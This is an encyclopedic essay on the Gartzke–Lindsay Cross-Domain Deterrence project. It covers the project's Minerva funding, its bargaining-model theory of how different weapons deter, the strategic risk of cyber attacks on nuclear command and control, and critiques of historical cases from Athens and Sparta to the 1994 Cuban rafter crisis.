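# The Cross-Domain Deterrence Project of Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay

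## How the project began and what it set out to explain

In 2013, the US Department of Defense began funding the Cross-Domain Deterrence project, a study of military threats. It examined how a country can use one kind of power, such as nuclear weapons or trade sanctions, to prevent an attack of another kind, such as a computer intrusion. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, led the project with Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer with degrees in computer science and political science. The project produced datasets, journal articles, an edited volume in 2019, and a book by Gartzke and Lindsay in 2024.

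### Threats, and what makes them work

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected harm or the chance of failure too high. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of harm. A missile submarine hidden in the Atlantic can destroy an invader's cities, and that threat may keep the invader's army at home even though the submarine can't stop it from crossing a border. Anti-aircraft missiles around an airfield deter by denial, because a commander who expects to lose his bombers before they reach the runway has little reason to send them, even if nobody would retaliate.

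Compellence uses threats to make an opponent change what it is doing. For example, a navy might blockade a port until the other side pulls its troops out of a disputed province.

Both kinds of threat depend on credibility, the degree to which the target believes the threatener would follow through. During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was far too small to hold the city. But its soldiers would have died in any Soviet attack, which made it easier for Moscow to believe that Washington would fight. Opponents may still misread a threat or simply not feel threatened by it, as James Lewis pointed out in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats*.

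A domain is a class of military means with its own operating conditions. At sea, for example, a destroyer can wait off a coast for weeks and then sail away, which an infantry division can't easily do. The Pentagon recognizes five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), and writers on deterrence often treat nuclear weapons as a sixth.

Cross-domain deterrence is the use of capabilities of one type to prevent attacks made with capabilities of another. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, gave the example of threatening economic sanctions or a military strike in response to a cyber attack. The Pentagon's list of domains doesn't include sanctions, so the project's idea was broader than its name suggests. It covered threats to respond by different means from those used in the attack.

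### Why the Cold War theory looked too narrow

Scholars developed classical deterrence theory with two nuclear powers in mind. Each knew roughly what weapons the other had, would probably know who had fired, and knew what the punishment for a nuclear attack would be. Satellites and computer networks made most of this less certain.

Suppose that a rival disables the satellites that US forces use to navigate and communicate, without immediately killing anyone. Shooting down the rival's satellites in return may hurt it much less, if its forces rely on them less. Nuclear retaliation would do far more harm, but a threat to use nuclear weapons over disabled satellites would be hard to believe. In *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011), Vincent Manzo worked through these problems using a hypothetical war between the United States and China. On worst-case assessments, he wrote,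 attacks in space and cyberspace might leave the United States "blind, deaf, and dumb" with almost no physical destruction, though nobody knew how well such attacks would work in a real war. He also asked where they would sit on an escalation ladder, the imagined sequence of steps from a minor clash to nuclear war, and what a proportionate response would be.

Networks also create an attribution problem. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, and an attacker in cyberspace can often hide or pose as someone else.

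Cross-domain deterrence is an old practice. The Cross-Domain Deterrence Project conceded on its home page that political actors have combined land and naval forces for coercion since antiquity. NATO spent decades threatening to answer Soviet tanks with nuclear weapons. The better case for a new theory is that there were now many more combinations, more actors who could use them, and much less shared understanding of which act would bring which response.

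### A phrase from the Pentagon

The project took its name from a concept that government officials and military commanders adopted near the end of the George W. Bush administration, as they confronted threats to military systems in space and cyberspace, according to the Munk School's *Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a University of Toronto notice of the 2019 volume. Recent examples included China's destruction of one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007 and a wave of cyberattacks that knocked Estonian banks and government websites offline that spring.

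In 2010 the Pentagon convened experts for what it called the 21st Century Cross-Domain Deterrence Initiative. Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor of public policy who later joined Gartzke and Lindsay's project, was an assistant secretary of defense at the time. Pellerin (2010) reported in *Lynn: Cyberspace Is New Domain of Warfare* that William Lynn, the deputy secretary, announced that October that the department was ready to add cyberspace to its list of domains.

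The 2010 initiative doesn't seem to have settled much. In June 2012 Bradley Roberts, then the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear and missile defense policy, told the director of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that he would welcome suggestions on how to think about cross-domain deterrence. The laboratory funded a study itself, and recounted the conversation in the preface to *Cross-Domain Deterrence in US–China Strategy*. In May 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay's team was still returning to the initiative, with a conference titled "A New Look at the 21st Century Cross Domain Deterrence Initiative".

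Nacht also co-wrote *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (Nacht, Schuster and Uribe, 2019), the 2019 volume's chapter on how American leaders had handled the problem before it had a name. The chapter compares the Korean War and the Cuban Missile Crisis with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It concludes that the United States generally limited itself at first to the domain where a crisis had started, then moved cautiously into others, trying to escalate in ways that wouldn't provoke retaliation.

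How well the pattern of restraint holds depends on how finely one divides the domains. Truman answered a land invasion of South Korea with aircraft and ships some days before he committed ground troops, and Kennedy's opening move against Soviet missiles on Cuban soil was a blockade at sea. Both presidents crossed domains almost immediately if land, sea and air count separately, but the pattern looks much stronger if all three are grouped as conventional force, with nuclear weapons as the other category. Stuxnet is awkward for another reason, because the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, in which case the American choice would have been about how to attack Iran's programme. Three famous cases can suggest a habit of caution, but they can't show how often American leaders broke it.

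### The 2013 award

The Minerva Initiative, the Defense Department's programme for university social science, funded a longer study. Minerva began in 2008 and paid for unclassified research. According to the National Academies, it made only one large grant in its first year before moving to regular open competitions.

Gartzke and Lindsay's award went to the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California research centre based in San Diego. Lindsay had worked there since 2011, first as a postdoctoral scholar. The *IGCC 2013 Annual Report* announced a five-year project called "Deterring Complex Threats: The Effects of Asymmetry, Interdependence, and Multi-polarity on International Strategy", with work to start in 2014.

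The institute suited the project. Its founder, the physicist Herbert York, had been the first director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The institute had long put social scientists in touch with researchers at Livermore and at Los Alamos, its older counterpart. It also already held two Minerva grants from the same funder, one on Chinese technology and one on terrorism and development, and expected both to run out within a couple of years.

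The project's two main questions were whether a more varied set of means changes the likelihood of conflict, and whether the choice of means changes the quality of deterrence, so that a threat made with ships, for example, works differently from one made with missiles or hackers. To study these questions, Gartzke and Lindsay divided the "complexity" of the modern world into parts in the grant abstract, which survives on cPASS's *Research* page. The first is asymmetry, where a cheap action can undermine an expensive source of power. The second is interdependence, the economic and technical ties that affect how willing states are to fight or compromise. The third is multipolarity, the spread of many types of weapon to a growing number of actors.

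The Cross-Domain Deterrence Project's team met outside scholars in La Jolla, California, on July 16, 2014. The notes from that day, *Cross-Domain Deterrence Workshop* (2014), mostly record disagreement. One view was that cross-domain deterrence was just classical deterrence, and that the same thing had happened in the 19th century whenever new weapons appeared. The reply was that a challenger in a well-understood contest can match each forbidden act to a likely punishment, but can't do this for new kinds of action. Someone suggested that the group might do better to drop domains from the discussion altogether. One complaint was that the standard terms "challenger" and "defender" tend to cast the United States as the defender even when it is the challenger, as in cyber operations against Iran.

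The participants had two contradictory hypotheses about the project's first question. Both started from the idea, familiar from Cold War theory, that a crisis frightens leaders partly because they may lose control of events. Complexity adds to that danger. It could make escalation more likely because more can go wrong, or less likely because leaders see the danger and hold back. Nobody at the workshop could say when one effect would outweigh the other.

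The discussion of Ukraine showed early on how hard it would be to tell whether deterrence had worked, because success means that something doesn't happen. Russia had seized Crimea that spring, and the United States had responded with diplomacy and financial sanctions. Some participants called this a failure of deterrence. Others answered that deterrence hadn't failed, because Washington had never tried to deter the seizure. Still others saw a success, because Russia had refrained from invading eastern Ukraine under Western pressure. Within about six weeks, however, Russian regular troops were fighting there, so what some had credited to deterrence was only a pause.

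### Who did what

In April 2014 the Cross-Domain Deterrence research group described itself as professors, research scientists and graduate students from San Diego, Berkeley, Livermore and Los Alamos. The project's later *Partners & Sponsors* page also lists the University of Maryland and the University of Toronto, where Lindsay had moved in 2015. Maryland's Center for International Development and Conflict Management brought experience with records of past crises and with simulated crises. Nacht's school at Berkeley was a partner throughout, and Los Alamos contributed scientists to the research team.

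Livermore's part is the best documented. Barnes, Bahney and colleagues wrote in *Cross Domain Deterrence* (2016) that the laboratory's specialists advised the social scientists on what new weapons could do, and its political scientists drafted a chapter on space. Livermore also led the computer modelling. It spent a year looking for a postdoctoral researcher to help but never found one. Rex Douglass, a candidate it turned down, went to San Diego instead and worked on the project's crisis data.

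The planned model was a simulation in which each agent represents a state or some other political actor. Every action affects several objectives at once. A new satellite, for example, helps its owner gather information but costs a lot of money. When one agent acts, each of the others updates a score for its own satisfaction, based on how much it cares about each objective. It also revises its guesses about how satisfied the other agents are, and these guesses may be wrong. An agent can then judge a possible move by what it would gain and how the move would affect the others' satisfaction. Barnes and colleagues admitted that they still needed to define the model more precisely. They meant to draw most of the actions and objectives from the historical data, and they left the large-scale runs to the project's fourth and fifth years, "if funded".

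Their August 2016 report still named the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation as the project's lead. The project later moved to the Center for Peace and Security Studies (cPASS), which Gartzke directed at the same university, and the later list of partners omits the institute.

### Four grants and a cancellation

In his CV, Lindsay (2026) lists four Minerva grants related to this line of work. He shared the first three with Gartzke and the fourth with colleagues including the wargaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider.

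| Grant | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring Complex Threats | 2013–2019 | $5,235,843 |
| An Empirical Approach to Cross-Domain Deterrence | 2015–2017 | $237,691 |
| Complex Linkages, Ambivalent Ties | 2021–2024 | $1,124,545 |
| Deterrence in Space—Integrated or Entangled? | 2023–2028 | $2,142,703 |

The first two grants, which together came to a little under $5.5 million, funded the project itself, with the second going to data. "Complex Linkages" studied economic interdependence. The last grant funded a study that used wargames to examine deterrence in space. It was based at Georgia Tech, where Lindsay has taught since 2021. According to Lindsay, the government terminated it in 2025 "along with all Minerva programs", before its planned end.

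Other records support Lindsay's account. The Department of Defense's (2025) list of terminated awards from March 2025 includes the Georgia Tech wargaming grant, with the same sum that Lindsay gives. It also includes the San Diego grant on economic interdependence under "additional terminations", which suggests that the award was still open after the 2024 end date in the CV. A related project that Gartzke ran with the US Air Force Academy is on the list as well. In the New York Times article *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, Myers (2025) reported that the Pentagon had "slashed funding" for Minerva. The journal Science reported that the cuts covered the entire initiative, in a passage that appears in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*.

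The Pentagon attributed the cancellations to fiscal responsibility and a focus on "mission-critical activities", in an announcement that Free Government Information reproduced. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes several other studies of deterrence. The main Cross-Domain Deterrence grant was unaffected because it had ended in 2019, but the wargames on space, one of the two new domains that had first worried the Pentagon, were stopped. Minerva's website also went offline, along with its reports on finished projects.

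## The theory: why different weapons deter differently

Gartzke and Lindsay built their theory on the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failure to reach a deal. The political scientist James Fearon published the best-known version in 1995. In the model, two states want the same thing, such as a province, and either could fight for it. War kills people and wastes money on both sides, so some division of the prize should leave both states better off than fighting.

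Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting a war over it. If both expect even odds of winning, each expects to win 50 on average and lose 20, which leaves 30. Each side therefore accepts any deal worth 30 or more, and both do better with a split between 30–70 and 70–30 than with war.

On this account, states still fight largely because they disagree about their odds of winning. They can't see each other's plans, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. A truthful warning is therefore hard to tell from a bluff. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compared this to an employee who wants a raise and has an offer from another firm. Her boss is more likely to believe her if she shows him the offer letter and starts packing. Governments do something similar when they mobilize an army, which is too expensive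 for most bluffers.

### Four aims under one name

Lindsay and Gartzke argued that "deterrence" refers to four different aims. A government may want influence, meaning that others believe its threats; power, meaning the ability to win if a threat fails; low costs; and a low risk of war. Most governments want all four, but the aims conflict, and the bargaining model doesn't determine which should matter most.

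In West Germany, NATO accepted a weaker defense to make its commitment to the country more believable. It massed troops near the eastern border. Spreading them across the depth of Western Europe would probably have made for a stronger defense, but it would have meant giving ground in West Germany first.

The authors matched three of the aims to military strategies. Coercion, which relies on threats, suits a government that mainly wants influence. Warfighting, which imposes an outcome by force, suits one that wants power and can bear the expense. Deception suits one that wants to keep expenses low. It includes spying, sabotage, disguise and disinformation, which all lead the victim to give something up without realizing it. A government that cares most about avoiding war can compromise or disarm, but the 2020 article set those choices aside as ordinary politics.

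### What armies, fleets and hackers are good for

The authors then judged how well six kinds of force serve the three remaining aims. "Depends" marks cases where they thought a force could help or hurt, depending on how a state uses it.

| Aim | Land | Sea | Air | Nuclear | Space | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (credibility) | Strong | Depends | Weak | Strong | Depends | Weak |
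| Power (effectiveness) | Depends | Strong | Strong | Depends | Strong | Depends |
| Low cost and risk (efficiency) | Weak | Depends | Depends | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The authors based these ratings on judgments from earlier scholarship, not on measurements, and called their analysis "extremely coarse". The reasons behind the ratings matter more than the ratings themselves.

Massed forces make threats believable. An army camped on a border is hard to hide, slow to move and expensive to feed, so an opponent can see that it is there, that it will probably still be there next month, and that its government cares enough to pay for it. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect through mass destruction, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. But nuclear threats are credible only over vital interests, so a rival may feel free to push on smaller matters.

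Mobility helps win battles. A fleet can carry heavy weapons to almost any coast and withdraw when the odds look bad. But an ally that depends on the fleet has to wonder whether it will leave in a crisis. Aircraft are faster and more fragile. A damaged warship may stay afloat and keep fighting, while a damaged aircraft usually crashes, so air forces rely even more on speed and stealth. The authors concluded that air power is excellent for fighting but, by itself, rather poor for showing how much a government cares.

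Secrecy saves money and lives. A satellite can photograph a missile base without putting a pilot at risk, and a hacker may be able to copy the base's plans. But governments have difficulty using hacking to make threats, because a threat detailed enough to be believed also reveals to the target which flaw to fix.

Missile submarines make excellent deterrents even though they are mobile and secretive, which seems to break the pattern. The authors explain that only the submarine's position is secret. An enemy knows that the submarine exists and what its missiles can do, but can't find it to destroy the missiles first, so retaliation is more certain. An ally might still prefer nuclear weapons on its own soil, where it can see them.

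Commandos are an exception on land because they depend on stealth and speed. They usually get both from other domains, carried by aircraft or ships, and they tend to do badly when regular troops outgun them. Ransomware is an exception in cyberspace because criminals do coerce people with it. They lock the victim's files before making any demand, and they ask for less than it would cost to replace the files.

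The exceptions weaken the table more than the reasoning behind it. An opponent learns little from knowing that a weapon operates at sea, since it could be either a destroyer or a missile submarine. Mass, mobility and secrecy explain the difference much better, and the domains are rough labels for them. Lindsay and Gartzke nearly conceded this when they predicted that much of the variation in practice would come from finer-grained mixtures of mass, maneuver and information. This approach risks explaining everything after the fact, so anyone testing the theory has to decide which property a weapon has before finding out whether it deterred anyone.

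### A secret attack on nuclear controls

Nuclear weapons and hacking differ most sharply in what happens when an opponent learns about them. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), which the Journal of Cybersecurity published in 2017, Gartzke and Lindsay argued that this difference makes the two dangerous together.

Soviet leaders paraded nuclear missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. They could do this because knowing about the missiles didn't help anyone stop them. Knowing about a hacking tool does help people stop it. Stuxnet took years to develop, but patches for the flaws it used came out within weeks of its discovery.

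The article concerns an attack on nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, headquarters and communication links that a government would use to detect an attack and order a response. These systems have failed by accident. The North American air defense command received false warnings of missile launches from faulty computer parts, and once from a training tape that someone had loaded into the live system. An intruder might be able to cause such failures on purpose, but he would have to get in and stay hidden, and the command caught these errors when they happened by accident.

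Some evidence suggests that the United States planned for this kind of attack during the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents on a secret American programme called Canopy Wing, which allegedly included using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay thought that such a scheme made sense only as preparation for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because the disruption would be temporary.

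The invented example, where the prize is worth 100 and each side would accept 30, shows why secrecy matters. One side secretly hacks the other's nuclear controls, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%. It now expects 95 from a war, minus the cost of 20, so it demands at least 75. The victim doesn't know about the hack and still demands at least 30. Together they demand at least 105 from a prize worth 100, so no deal can satisfy both.

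If the attacker could convince the victim that its odds of winning had fallen to 5%, the victim would expect to lose more from a war than it could gain, and would settle for almost anything. But without proof the claim would look like a bluff, and proof would let the victim repair the flaw, returning its odds to 50%. Gartzke and Lindsay called this the cyber commitment problem.

In the example, a deal disappears only if the attacker's odds rise above 90%, so an attacker with serious doubts about whether the malware will work may still prefer to settle. If the victim guessed that something was wrong and put its own chances at 44%, it would accept 24, and a deal would be just possible. Gartzke and Lindsay accepted that general worry about hacking might make nuclear states more careful, but they still expected states to underestimate the danger.

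The larger difficulty is that nuclear war would cost far more than 20. Once the two sides' combined costs exceed the value of the prize, no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. The article therefore explains the danger another way, by treating a nuclear crisis as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A leader who has secretly disabled the other side's missiles has much less to fear from war and sees no need to back down. His opponent doesn't know about the sabotage and holds firm too, expecting him to give in. They can end up at war even though there was a deal both preferred.

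Soper (2019), in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game*, formalized the idea by adding pre-emptive cyber attacks on nuclear controls to the standard game of Chicken. Soper analysed versions where the players know each other's cyber capabilities and others where they have to guess, and found both stabilizing and destabilizing effects. This fits the informal argument reasonably well, since a player who knows he is at a disadvantage has a reason to back down.

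Much therefore depends on whether the victim finds the intrusion. If it does but can't fix the problem in time, it may back down or launch its missiles while it still can. Most earlier writers had worried about that launch, but Gartzke and Lindsay thought an undetected attack more dangerous, because a state that knows it has become weaker can choose to compromise. A concession won this way may not last, however, since the victim can go back on it after repairing its systems. A victim that finds and repairs the flaw at once has still learned that its rival was preparing to disarm it, which is likely to make the crisis worse, and even a false alarm could have the same effect.

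The authors considered a crisis between a strong state and a weak one the most dangerous, with the United States and North Korea as their main example. The stronger side has the skill to hack the weaker one and a good reason to try, because it might escape nuclear retaliation altogether if its opponent has only a few weapons. When they wrote, North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no dependable way to deliver them. It has since tested missiles with intercontinental range, so an American president would risk more if a hack failed.

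### How many states could do it

In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay thought that perhaps only a few states with mature signals intelligence agencies could carry out such attacks. Lindsay gave a broader estimate in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), writing that most nuclear-armed states had some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear controls, although getting remote access would be hard.

In his 2025 book *Age of Deception*, Lindsay still held that serious hacking takes a capable organization and wrote that AI was unlikely to change the basic patterns. Healey (2026) disagreed in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*. He pointed to hackers in their teens and early twenties who had broken into Microsoft, and to a Cloud Security Alliance warning that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos help attackers find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch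 them.

Healey did agree with Lindsay about operations against very well-defended targets, and nuclear controls ought to be among them. But the 2016 estimate rested partly on how much expert labour an attack required, and AI can now do much of it. An attacker would still need a way into networks that may have no connection to the internet. If more states can manage that, the danger the article describes no longer comes mostly from what the United States might do to weaker countries.

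### Complexity and integrated deterrence

The cyber-nuclear problem is one example in a wider argument about complexity. Some combinations of new and old weapons help. Satellites, for example, make it harder to prepare a surprise attack, which should make everyone a little safer. Other combinations do harm, as when hacking undermines nuclear deterrence. Lindsay and Gartzke concluded that governments must choose between different kinds of weapons, or "guns and guns", as well as between guns and butter.

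They applied this to integrated deterrence, the Biden administration's policy of combining all military and non-military tools, along with allies, into one deterrent effort. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, introduced the phrase in April 2021. The 2022 National Security Strategy defined it as a "seamless combination of capabilities".

Gartzke and Lindsay (2024), in *The U.S. Department of Deterrence*, doubted that any such combination could be seamless. The policy's appeal comes from combined-arms warfare, in which tanks, infantry and aircraft cover each other's weaknesses. In battle they share the goal of winning, but deterrence has several goals, and better coordination between the services won't remove the conflicts between those goals. Gartzke and Lindsay describe this as a conflict between "winning" and "warning". Drones, for instance, keep a country's own pilots out of danger,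 but an opponent may reasonably wonder whether a government that risks none of its people cares very much.

Secret weapons are the clearest case. The essay quotes General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, as saying "You can't deter people if everything you have is in the black", meaning classified. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, succeeds if it never uses them. Cyber Command spent most of its first decade arguing that deterrence didn't suit cyberspace, and instead adopted a policy of constant activity against opponents. It then had to explain how it contributed to integrated deterrence.

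The authors added that opponents adapt. A country that deters tank invasions very well gives its rivals a reason to try something else, perhaps sabotage or hacking, so it will tend to face the contests it prepared for least. The authors concluded that any strategy of integrated deterrence is "destined for disintegration".

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Their 2020 article includes an example of integration easing a trade-off. Late in the Cold War, NATO planned to use aircraft against Soviet reinforcements in Eastern Europe, which improved its chances of holding the front without pulling its troops back from the border. NATO gained power and kept its influence. The theory does establish that a government has to decide what it wants most, and that new weapons can make the decision easier or harder.

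American policy has since changed its emphasis. Wirtz (2025) asked whether the second Trump administration would keep integrated deterrence. In January, the Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, issued its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which promises to defend the homeland, deter China "through strength, not confrontation", get allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuild the defense industry. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026), the strategy also calls for a "favorable balance of military power" in the Indo-Pacific.

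A list of priorities is closer to what Gartzke and Lindsay recommended than a promise of seamlessness is. But the strategy may not have made the hard choices either. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026) cited an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who objected that the strategy ranks threats by importance and then implies that the United States can deal with the greater and lesser ones at the same time. A favorable balance of power also does not solve the problem in the 2024 essay, because forces that could win a war over Taiwan might not persuade China that the United States would fight one.

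### *Elements of Deterrence* and its reviewers

Gartzke and Lindsay's 2024 book, *Elements of Deterrence*, combined the project's theory with its statistical work, in revised versions of earlier articles and some new chapters. They summed up their findings in the phrase "all good things do not go together". They also added accommodation, the aim that the 2020 article had set aside, which means reducing the risk of war through concessions or cooperation, and they renamed warfighting "defense".

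Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, called the book "the authoritative scholarly work" on integrated deterrence. He raised no objections and accepted its main lesson for governments, that they should settle their preferences before looking for a strategy. McManus (2025) and Sukin (2025) were among five scholars who reviewed the book for *Perspectives on Politics*. The editors' introduction to that issue, *Technology, Non-State Actors and the Crisis of Liberal Governance* (2025), quotes McManus's description of Gartzke and Lindsay's ambition, "to change how we fundamentally think about deterrence". It also reports that Sukin, Janice Stein and Stephen Quackenbush all saw value in the contrast between winning and warning.

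The book's broad use of the word "deterrence" deserves more criticism than Kroenig gave it. Deterrence in the usual sense is a kind of persuasion, and a hacker hiding inside a network isn't persuading anyone. The 2020 article itself treated deception as logically distinct from coercion. If deception and concessions both count as deterrence, almost any security policy does, and the finding that deterrence involves trade-offs becomes less surprising.

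Gartzke and Lindsay would presumably answer that governments already use "deterrence" this way. Leaders who ask for it usually want to get their way cheaply and without a war, and to win if war comes. Separating those wishes is useful even for someone who would keep the narrower definition.

A more specific worry is that the project's classification of space is inconsistent. In the 2020 table, space forces are strong for winning wars and for saving money. In Kroenig's summary of the book, they are best suited to accommodation, because they make military activity easier to see. The July 2024 essay groups space with cyberspace as suited to intelligence and deception. A reconnaissance satellite can do all of these things, since the same photograph might confirm that a rival is complying with an arms treaty or help aim a missile at its base. The satellite's effect on deterrence depends on how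 its owner uses the photograph and whether the rival knows.

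## What the historical cases in the 2019 volume show

Gartzke and Lindsay edited the 2019 volume *Cross-Domain Deterrence: Strategy in an Era of Complexity* before they published their ranking of domains. It has fifteen chapters, including their own introduction and conclusion. The other contributors were scholars and national security practitioners who didn't all agree, and the editors say they held back most of their own position.

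The volume's general proposition is that how a state chooses to deter affects the quality of the deterrence it gets. This implies that two threats of equal harm can differ in effectiveness if they rely on different weapons. Several contributors examined the proposition using historical cases from ancient Greece to the end of the Cold War.

### Athens and Sparta

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, wrote the volume's chapter on Athens and Sparta. In the mid-fifth century BC, Athens had more than 300 triremes, oared warships built for ramming. Long walls joined the city to its port, so it could bring in supplies by sea during a siege. Sparta had the best infantry in Greece and perhaps six times as many soldiers as Athens. In *Thucydides and the Long War Problem* (2017), Rovner argued that "something like cross-domain deterrence" kept the peace for a time, because neither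 city wanted to fight where the other was strong.

War began in 431 BC, when each side thought it could win without meeting the other's main force. Athens, which had money for about three years of fighting, raided the Spartan coast, probably hoping that the helots, the serfs who farmed Sparta's land, would revolt. Sparta marched into Athenian territory to tempt the Athenians out from behind their walls, and hoped that Persia would lend its navy. Neither plan brought a quick victory, and the war lasted 27 years. The imbalance that had discouraged war now prolonged it, since whichever side did badly could retreat to safety on land or at sea. Sparta broke off promising landings in 429 and 428, and in 418 Athens sent only a small force to a battle that might have ruined Sparta on land.

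Rovner inferred that this kind of deterrence fails when leaders persuade themselves that they have found a way around the enemy's strength. In *The Real Thucydides Trap* (2026), he applied the idea to China, which is strongest on land in East Asia, and the United States, which is strongest at sea. Each military plans to blind the other in the first days of a war and expects artificial intelligence to speed up its decisions. Rovner doubted that either plan would end a war quickly. He pointed out that American forces had recently bombed more than 13,000 targets in Iran, a much weaker country, without making its government give in.

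However, Sparta's caution before the war may have had little to do with the Athenian fleet. Rovner himself says that Spartan leaders disliked sending their army abroad because the helots might rebel while it was away. That fear would have kept many soldiers at home even if Athens had no fleet.

The contrast between a land power and a sea power is also too simple. Nash (2018), in *Sea Power in the Peloponnesian War*, objected that it makes sea power seem relevant only to Athens, when Sparta won only after taking to the sea itself. Persia eventually paid for much of the Spartan fleet, so the hope of Persian help was premature but not absurd. Sparta ended the stalemate by acquiring the naval force it had lacked. Any comparison with China has to include that possibility, since China has been building a large navy for decades.

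### Aircraft over a battlefield

Phil Haun's chapter, *Air Power versus Ground Forces* (2019), concerns deterrence within a war that has already started. An army that wants to attack usually has to gather its vehicles and move them along roads, where aircraft can find them. If the enemy commands the air, a sensible commander spreads his units out and hides them. This protects his tanks, but he has to give up his attack, and his scattered units are vulnerable if the opposing army advances. Haun argued that this effect on the enemy's choices makes command of the air valuable, and that it can help an invader as much as a defender. How well it works depends on whether the aircraft can find and hit their targets, on conditions such as the weather, and on whether friendly troops are nearby.

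The battle of Khafji shows how hard it is to separate this effect from ordinary destruction. In late January 1991, during the air campaign that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Iraqi armored forces crossed into Saudi Arabia and occupied Khafji. They may have wanted to draw coalition troops into a ground battle while Iraq could still maneuver. Coalition aircraft broke up the Iraqi columns following them, and Saudi and Qatari troops retook the town. According to a study described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, air power had a new ability to stop moving armor at night, at short notice and without a coordinated ground counterattack.

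The Iraqis had moved their tanks under hostile aircraft, so deterrence had failed. If they attempted nothing similar afterward, they may have learned to stay dispersed, as Haun would predict, or they may have lost too much equipment to try again. To tell which, a historian would need to know what Iraqi commanders who still had working tanks decided to do, and why. Ground forces also deserve some of the credit along with air power, because a scattered army loses much less by waiting if nobody is about to attack it on the ground.

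Haun's claim is compatible with Gartzke and Lindsay's later judgment that air power is weak at making threats believable, though the two seem to conflict. Before a war, an opponent may doubt that the aircraft will ever come. Once they are bombing him every night, he no longer doubts it and only has to decide whether to put his tanks on the road.

### American secrets and Soviet leaders

Brendan Green and Austin Long examined how to threaten an opponent with a capability that must stay secret, a problem that also arises in hacking. In the late Cold War, the United States prepared for counterforce, attacks on Soviet nuclear weapons or their control systems to limit the damage they could do. Some of its plans depended on secret methods of collecting intelligence and on electronic links for passing data. Revealing how these worked would have let the Soviet Union develop countermeasures, but the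 bargaining model suggests that keeping them secret made war more likely.

Green and Long used evidence from senior Soviet leaders and found that the United States had several ways to convey what it could do without fully revealing how. They concluded that the counterforce strategy influenced Soviet perceptions and policy.

In their follow-up article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long argued that a state is more willing to risk revealing a secret capability if it could replace it, and if it doubts that its rival can respond with countermeasures. They found support for this in the Cold War contest over missile submarines. Revealing a way to track enemy submarines was less risky for a navy that had several, because it could still use the others if the rival countered that one.

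*The Essence of Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Sweijs and Zilincik, 2021) describes a proposal that states should build more hacking tools than they need and use some as demonstrations, since the flaws these tools exploit won't last anyway. This weakens the cyber commitment problem for an attacker with tools to spare, but an attacker with only one way into a rival's nuclear controls would still have to keep it secret.

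Soviet leaders had other reasons to be impressed. In a review for ISSF, a forum on international security studies, one scholar recalled the strategist Edward Luttwak's advice that navies should move their fleets to cast a "shadow" over decisions in hostile capitals. American warships were in plain view, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the secrets. Moscow also learned from spies. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviet Union secret material in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until 1985. He gave Soviet leaders accurate information that Washington hadn't meant to reveal. Even good evidence that they feared American counterforce doesn't establish that they would otherwise have attacked.

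### Migration as pressure

In her chapter on compellence, Kelly Greenhill found that weak actors have often forced stronger states to change their policies by creating or manipulating movements of people across borders. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that compellence is generally harder than deterrence. Liberal democracies are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure because they have usually promised to protect refugees and their voters tend to disagree about how many to admit.

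Cuba's 1994 confrontation with the United States is a well-known example. That August, after rioting in Havana, Fidel Castro announced that his government would no longer stop people from leaving by sea. More than 30,000 set out on rafts and small boats within weeks, and the United States took most of those it picked up to its base at Guantánamo Bay. In September, Cuba agreed to stop the departures, and the United States agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year by legal routes, a concession Cuba couldn't have won by threatening Florida with its navy.

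Castro may not have been trying to coerce anyone, at least at first. Cuba's economy had collapsed after Soviet aid ended, and letting discontented people leave was a way to relieve pressure at home. Washington used the crisis to end its practice of letting in nearly everyone it rescued at sea, and it kept the trade embargo that Castro badly wanted lifted, so the outcome was not a simple defeat for the United States. Castro got something from the crisis, but how well he succeeded depends on what he wanted.

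The claim that weak actors have "often" succeeded also needs care, because successes are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. A government that privately ignores such a threat leaves little trace of it, and rulers who expect to fail may never make one. Greenhill's examples do establish that Schelling's rule has exceptions, and that the kind of pressure matters, since a government that could sink an invading fleet without much hesitation can't do the same to a raft full of families.

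### From single cases to a general claim

A case study can trace how something worked. For instance, the record of the Peloponnesian War describes Spartan captains turning back on hearing that Athenian triremes were close, which is good evidence that the fleet influenced their decisions. This evidence doesn't show how often land powers avoid war with sea powers. Estimating that would require counting the rivalries that never led to war along with the famous wars.

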